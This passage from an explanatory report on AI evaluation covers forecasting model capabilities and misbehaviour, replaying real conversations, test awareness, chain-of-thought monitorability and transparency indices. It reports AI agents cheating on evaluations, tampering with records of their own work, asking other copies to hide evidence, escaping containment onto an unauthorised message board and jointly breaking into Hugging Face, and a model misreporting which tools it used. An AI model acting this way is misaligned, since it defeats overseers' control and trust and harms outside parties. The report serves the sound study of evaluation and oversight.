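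Unlike the rule of three, this method depends on an assumption about how the most extreme risks are distributed, and a sample of 1,000 may be too small to show that distribution. The forecasts have no error bars, and each is based on only ten prompts, so another sample could give quite a different answer. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas commercial models handle billions of requests. Both methods assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test. That is doubtful when people are trying to break the model, because they adapt to what works.

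### Why loss is easier to forecast than skill

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and they track its progress with the loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Because the loss averages over a huge number of tokens, it reflects many small improvements and usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, C. A common formula is:

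L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power the developer used, and a and b describe how quickly the rest shrinks as computing power increases.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also predicted the model's pass rate on a subset of programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast. For example, larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

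Ganguli and colleagues had drawn attention to this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80% of the time. In the same year, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones.

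Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. Improving the success rate per step from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden jump even though each step improved gradually. Small tests add to this impression because, by the rule of three, a model that fails all of 100 questions could still have a success rate of up to 3%.

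This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. The finance office can't pay an amount that has only most of its digits right, so it needs a forecast of the all-or-nothing score. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests forecasting a smoother quantity first and then converting it into that score.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) used small models to forecast a larger model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, and then its accuracy from that loss. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The small models needed only 1% of the computing power of the large ones. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling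 in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could change the pattern completely. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one benchmark will work on another.

Other forecasters extrapolate from released models. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best agents would solve 87% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat too high but close enough to be useful.

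Checking such forecasts requires a trustworthy score for the new model. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It instead used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but because this judgement assumed the trend had continued, it can't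 also test whether it did.

### Measuring the gap between test data and field data

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Keller and colleagues work, lists as an open question how well pre-deployment evaluations predict a model's functionality, risk and impacts after release.

Part of the answer depends on whether the test included the situations that arise in the field. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, propose combinatorial coverage as a way to compare two sets of data. The evaluator describes each case by a few features and lists the combinations of values that occur in each set. The gap is then:

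Gap = combinations found in the field but not in the test / all combinations found in the field

Suppose the finance office describes invoices by supplier (regular or new), text (typed or handwritten) and scan (clear or blurred). There are three ways to pair these features, and each gives four pairs of values, making 12 in all. The vendor's test has typed, clear invoices from both kinds of supplier. Its handwritten invoices and its blurred ones come only from regular suppliers, and no invoice is both handwritten and blurred. The test therefore includes each value but only nine of the 12 pairs. The missing pairs are new supplier with handwriting, new supplier with blur, and handwriting with blur. If all 12 pairs occur in the office's own invoices, the gap is 3/12, or 25%.

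The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because it shows the office which invoices to add to the test. The percentage ignores how common each combination is, so the three missing pairs could account for half of the office's invoices or for one in 10,000. It also depends on the chosen features, so a test with no gaps on these three features might still contain no invoices in foreign currencies. Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure by predicting how a model trained on one data set would perform on another. The measure is harder to apply to open-ended conversations, which have no agreed list of features.

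### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can sample real conversations without having to list their features. OpenAI described tests of this kind in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later compared their forecasts with what happened after release. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
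2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to label misbehaviour in the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
4. After release, label real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about which tools it had used. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, but the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. They also analysed earlier models in the GPT-5 series retrospectively.

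In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that previously caused misbehaviour, predicted it in seven.

Replaying conversations did less well when compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not better on average. It did better in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most, but a developer can't identify them before release.

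Across three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a method can get a high correlation just by distinguishing the common kinds from the rare ones. As with the Brier score, the comparison with a simple benchmark is more informative than the correlation.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. They have since fixed what they think was the main difference,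 but only forecasts for later models can show whether this worked.

The actual rate of misbehaviour also changes after a model is released. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions after release may explain some of this.

The finance office couldn't rely on these forecasts directly, because the ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, requests from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data.

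Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate those systems, with help from copies of the original code and records of past responses. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. Without the code and records, it did so 11.6% of the time.

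### Models that recognise tests

A test can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, even if the test resembles real use in every way the evaluator thought to check. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests about 99% or more of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, often revealed which records were tests.

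A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted. In 27% of cases from tests for scheming, where a model might covertly pursue its own aims, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures exclude cases in which the model noticed but didn't write it down.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models act as their developers intend. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of the model, but did not treat this as much evidence because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

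This makes it hard to interpret a test that finds no misbehaviour. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that testers could see it doing so. If later models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Replaying real conversations helps by removing the obvious signs of a test, but evaluators still have to invent dangerous situations that rarely or never occur in those conversations.

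### What earlier tests had anticipated before the Hugging Face attack

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

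METR carried out its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigation covered little beyond the week of the attack, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Most of the evidence about earlier events therefore comes from OpenAI and from tests of GPT-5.6 done before the attack.

| Behaviour in July | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|
| Cheating on the evaluation | METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way |
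| Going beyond the assigned task | OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 did this more than GPT-5.5 in coding tests, though still rarely |
| Tampering with records of their own work | METR had noted concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy to hide evidence |
| Unauthorised messages and internet access | OpenAI staff had seen both in late May, outside any test designed to look for them |
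| Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack | Neither company's report describes a test that anticipated this |
| Breaking into an outside company's systems | OpenAI's tests had found GPT-5.6 unable to attack well-defended targets from start to finish without help |

The tests had anticipated the cheating better than its scale or consequences. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes that she had expected that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created several helpers. She had also assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. In fact, the agents had already found a way to work out the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They wrongly believed that it would reject answers obtained by cheating. A test that looked only for stolen answers would have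 missed the main motive.

OpenAI's finding about GPT-5.6's abilities may have been correct, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast for all of OpenAI's models, however many were working together. A different model led the attack, and measuring a single agent's ability does not measure what hundreds can do by sharing discoveries.

The rule of three would have failed here for a similar reason. If 3,000 isolated agents had caused no incident, the rule would have put the rate below 1 in 1,000 per agent. But the agents in July were not independent. After one set up the message board, others found it and joined in.

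OpenAI already had data that showed some of the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Staff saw the messages and internet access in May, but different staff led the response to a related security incident on 5 July and didn't realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

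The unsolved tasks were another possible warning. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that some tasks were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. An evaluator could have listed them beforehand and more closely watched the agents working on them, although the link between unsolved tasks and this kind of misbehaviour became clear only later.

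OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring did not cover the July evaluation. The claim is weaker evidence than a forecast because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already knew about.

In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The July figures therefore don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. A forecast based on ChatGPT conversations would also have been little help in predicting what the same models would do in an internal evaluation without those safeguards.

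The harm also occurred before any public release of the research model, so forecasts of behaviour after release would not have covered it. OpenAI had closed the agents' known routes and restarted its evaluations, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and each other. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies have since issued for incidents during training and evaluation. The guidance recommends that developers confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work.

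## How well people predict a model, and whether explanations help

Assessors and replayed conversations give the finance office forecasts, but they don't teach the clerk how the invoice model works. A common argument for transparency is that explanations teach people how a model works, so they know what to expect from it. Researchers test this argument by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output on a given input, with or without an explanation.

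### The basic experiment

Participants first study examples of a model's work and predict its outputs on new inputs. They then see explanations and predict again. The explanations' score is the gain in accuracy. If a clerk correctly predicts an invoice-processing model's output on 24 of 40 invoices before seeing the explanations and 28 of 40 afterwards, accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, so the score is 10 percentage points.

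*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of this test, adapted from a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, and predict its output for an edited version of that input. For example, the clerk might see that the model entered £450 from a one-page invoice, and predict what it would enter if the total were on a second page.

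When testing whether explanations help people predict a model, the explanation must not reveal the answer. If a model explains, "I entered £450 because the line marked 'total due' says £450," a clerk can name its output on that invoice without learning anything about what it will enter on the next one. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of examples and tested their predictions on another. Three earlier studies had used the same examples for both.

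People can also score well by working out the right answer and ignoring the model. If the invoice model is right 80% of the time, a clerk who reads every invoice correctly will predict its output 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's right and wrong outputs, which would reduce that clerk's score to 50%. They also required a prediction for every input, because letting people skip the hard ones would favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.

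### Showing people the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; conference paper 2021) tested a very direct kind of transparency. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

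In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. On ordinary apartments, all four versions gave the same rounded prices, so differences between those groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices most accurately. Those who could see the eight-feature formula did worst of the four groups, so seeing the formula was not enough by itself to make predictions accurate. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

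People who could see a model's two-feature formula predicted the model better than people whose model used a hidden eight-feature formula. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely, even though both groups would have made better estimates by copying it.

The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the model added $1.05 million to its price for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. People without a model gave lower estimates, though there was no real sale price to compare with.

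A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and a visible formula no longer affected how well they corrected its errors. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less well, but the difference was not significant among people who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

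A clerk could make the same kind of mistake with an invoice. A clerk who knows that the model always enters the figure next to the word "total" can easily predict its output, but might still not notice when that figure is only a subtotal.

These experiments used one simple model and members of the public, who had little time for each apartment. People with more time can use a visible formula to find errors very well. The researchers used the model's formula to work out which apartments it would overprice. The finance office might therefore benefit more from giving such a formula to an auditor before buying the model than from displaying the formula beside every invoice.

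### Explaining models that are too complex to show

A neural network has too many parameters to read as a formula, so researchers have developed explanation methods that summarise its behaviour. Hase and Bansal tested five of them with 32 students, who made more than 2,100 predictions. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the networks' outputs correctly 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for census records.

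| Method | What the student sees | Change, film reviews (points) | Change, census records (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the five features with the most influence | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly always leads to the same output | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that changes the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
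| Composite | The other four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the results by type of test, the prototype method had a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance if none of the methods worked.

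The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It could also have overstated any benefit, because every group received explanations and the measured gain includes any improvement from just seeing the examples a second time.

### Explanations in the model's own words

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model's written explanations of its answers help people predict its answers to other questions. For example, if a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too.

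Chen and colleagues measured the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of answers readers infer from an explanation that match the model's actual answers. It excludes questions for which readers said the explanation didn't imply an answer. If readers can infer an answer to six of ten related questions and the model gives that answer to five of those, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is the variety of questions to which an explanation applies. It matters because a very narrow explanation can be precise and still give readers almost no information.

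On yes-or-no questions, the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but said it was not hard to find pork belly there. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify answers it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They did not measure how well people predicted the answers without explanations, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

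People form expectations about a model even without explanations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers to its performance on other questions. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' successes didn't follow the pattern people expected.

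Later experiments restored a comparison that Chen and colleagues had left out, between predictions made with and without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor forecasts a model's answer to a new question twice, and only its access to the explanation changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained each answer. Five other language models then predicted their answers about a second case, which came from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two details.

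The score is the normalised simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting the model from 60% to 70%, it removes 25% of their errors (0.10/0.40). An increase from 90% to 95% removes 50%. This measure becomes unstable when accuracy without an explanation is close to 100%, because its denominator is then very small.

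Explanations from all 18 models made predictions of their answers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 35.6%, and even a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

It is less clear that the explanations described how the models had reached their answers. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the open Gemma 3 models. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. It appeared in all five model families, but about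 nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of the gain seems to come from any good argument for the answer.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For most of the larger models, about 6% to 9% of explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. Explanations helped least on dilemmas like this one, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

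The predictors were language models, so the experiment shows that the explanations contain useful information, but it does not show that a clerk would use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. The experiment's method also works best on questions with a few possible answers. Extending it to free text, such as a letter to a supplier, remains unsolved.

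### Reading the reasoning behind an answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text isn't written for the user, so it may contain things the model's explanation leaves out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and it might predict whether the agent cheated or relied on a hint.

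OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the evaluator changes something, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.
- **Process:** the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
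- **Outcome property:** the evaluator can establish independently whether, say, a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to detect this from the reasoning or actions.

The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it, multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Accuracy would be misleading here. If only 2% of the work involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, but its g-mean² would be 0.

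A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of 10,000 tasks. The monitor that scores 0.72 would flag 80 of the 100 tasks with cheating and 990 of the 9,900 without, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct.

Monitorability tests differ from simulatability tests in what the reader is allowed to see. An explanation that reveals the answer spoils a simulatability test, but a monitor needs reasoning that reveals cheating. Monitorability therefore measures how well someone can detect what a model has done or is doing, not how well they can predict what it will do on the next task.

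OpenAI found that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them.

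OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The questions helped monitors, but less when the monitors could read only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. This preliminary result suggests that asking a model to explain itself reveals less than reading its reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a simpler check. A language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The check requires no special test tasks, but it isn't designed to detect deliberate concealment. OpenAI has released code and most of its test data so that other developers can report the same score, although it left out evaluations that use private or restricted data.

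Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing their predictions, but their answers can be misleading. The students in Hase and Bansal's study gave composite explanations some of the highest ratings, but these explanations did not clearly improve the students' predictions. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how precise it was. They warn that training models to produce explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

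*Perceived System Predictability*, published in July 2026, uses a set of statements instead of a single question to measure more carefully how well people feel they can predict a system. The researchers wrote 60 candidate statements and revised them down to 40 after six experts rated their relevance and clarity. They cut the list to 12 after 25 crowdworkers restated the items in their own words and explained their ratings. Another 200 people then rated these 12 after seeing examples from one of five versions of an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes. The final scale has six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." People rate each one from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

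The answers to the six statements were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.96 out of 1), which also suggests that the statements overlap a good deal. Scores varied as intended between the five versions of the system, and differences between the versions accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. This is evidence that the scale responds to real differences in predictability, at least when people have no opinion about the right answer.

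A second study of 200 people used a program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive by adding up scores for their words. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the program's output on new sentences, and then filled in the scale. Some saw each word's influence as a heatmap or a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

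The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. A more complex model, which allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors, linked higher scores on the scale to moderately better predictions, and higher trust to worse ones. The researchers conclude that the scale predicts correctness, but this is true only in the more complex model. An office could learn almost nothing about a clerk's accuracy from the clerk's score alone.

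Heatmaps made people feel more able to predict the program than bar charts did, even though both showed the same information and the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The study doesn't show whether heatmaps gave people too much confidence or bar charts gave them too little. Noise made predictions worse but didn't significantly change how able people felt to predict the program. The researchers suggest that people relied on their own reading of each review and so didn't notice how little they knew about the program.

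### When an explanation improves predictions

Transparency makes a model more predictable when it gives people a rule that they can apply to new cases and that the model follows. The two-feature price formula met both conditions. The model also followed the eight-feature formula, but people couldn't apply it in their heads. GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures was easy to apply, but the model did not follow it in the next case.

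When either condition fails, people may still become more confident. Even the two-feature formula raised confidence in the first apartment experiment. People who could see it rated their confidence that the model's prices were right a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-feature version, although the prices were the same. The second experiment found no significant difference, so the effect is probably small or depends on the setting.

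The finance office can test for this before it pays for explanations. It could give them to a randomly chosen half of its clerks, ask all the clerks to forecast which new invoices the model will misread, and compare the two groups' accuracy and confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, the office would need about 1,250 independent forecasts from each group. If the explanations raise confidence but not accuracy, they could make matters worse, because clerks who feel sure of the model may check fewer of its amounts.

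## Scoring how much developers disclose

The finance office can test a vendor's explanations on its own clerks, but only the vendor knows where the training data came from, who tested the model before release and how updates are handled. Three instruments set out what a vendor should disclose, and they produce different kinds of results.

| Instrument | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021, a standard | What a system offers each of five groups of people | A level from 0 to 5 for each group (ordinal) |
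| ISO/IEC 12792:2025, a standard | The kinds of information someone might need about an AI system | Categories (nominal) and no score |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, a research project | What a company discloses about its main model | Number of yes-or-no items satisfied, out of 100 |

### Levels for different groups of people

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard for autonomous systems, which can be software or robots, published by the engineers' professional body IEEE. Winfield and colleagues, who helped draft it, explain its design in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021). They treat transparency as a testable property that differs from one audience to another, and define separate levels for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

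The levels for users run roughly as follows.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documentation with general principles and examples of expected behaviour |
| 2 | Interactive training material for rehearsing with the system |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

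An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with fictional systems, including a robot toy, and the same procedure works for the invoice model. Suppose the vendor supplies a manual with sample invoices, a practice account for clerks and a button that shows why the model entered the latest amount. Clerks cannot ask what the model would enter if the total were on a second page, so the system stops at level 3 for users. If the system keeps no record of its decisions, an accident investigator will learn far less from it than a clerk does.

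The result is a profile with one level for each group. Averaging a 3 for users and a 0 for investigators would give 1.5, which describes neither group. The profile also makes contracts easy to write, since the office can demand level 4 for its clerks without paying for level 5. But finding that the button exists does not show that its reasons are correct, so they need a separate test.

### Why a taxonomy gives no score

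ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, a structured list of kinds of information with an agreed meaning for each. It groups them by whether they concern the context of use, the whole system, the model inside it or the datasets. For the invoice model, the information could include its intended use, the arrangements for human review, the model's measured performance and where its training invoices came from.

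Suppose the vendor writes "a mixture of public and licensed documents" under data sources. The taxonomy provides a category for this statement but no test of whether it is enough. Scoring also requires a threshold for each item, a rule for combining the items and a procedure for checking the evidence. Because users have to add these themselves, two buyers could both follow the standard and reach opposite verdicts on the same vendor.

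The taxonomy still helps buyers compare vendors, because vendors who use the same headings give answers that can be read side by side. In the four-level framework of Wallach and colleagues, the taxonomy supplies part of the definition but not the measurement instrument.

### One hundred yes-or-no items

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers and customers adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers of these models on 100 indicators in three domains: the resources used to build the model ("upstream"), the model itself, and its distribution and use ("downstream").

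*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a satisfactory answer. One indicator covers whether the developer discloses a protocol for versioning and retiring the model, which matters to an office concerned about unannounced changes. In 2024 Amazon said it labelled each version, notified customers of new ones and gave them time to migrate. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models, though its cloud service assigned each model a stage in its life cycle. Wan and colleagues class this as a regression.

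Developers do not get half a point for a partial disclosure. Meta disclosed both the type and the number of the processors that trained its model in 2024 but only the type in 2025, which was not enough to earn the point. A developer can still keep its point with a less precise answer. AI21 Labs once listed 768 processors of one kind and 2,048 of another, later gave "about 1,500" in a rough 60:40 split, and its score did not change.

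For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote reports that addressed every indicator, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public documents. Two team members scored each report independently, then discussed their disagreements. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond initially, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

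Companies have contested their scores since the index began. All ten companies responded to their draft scores in 2023, and eight disputed some of them.

### Three editions and a misleading fall

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) interpreted the fall as a decline in disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised more caution because the criteria had changed. In mid-October 2026, Exame still described the index as in its third edition, so the 2025 results appear to be the latest.

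| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 kept, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who compiled the reports | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

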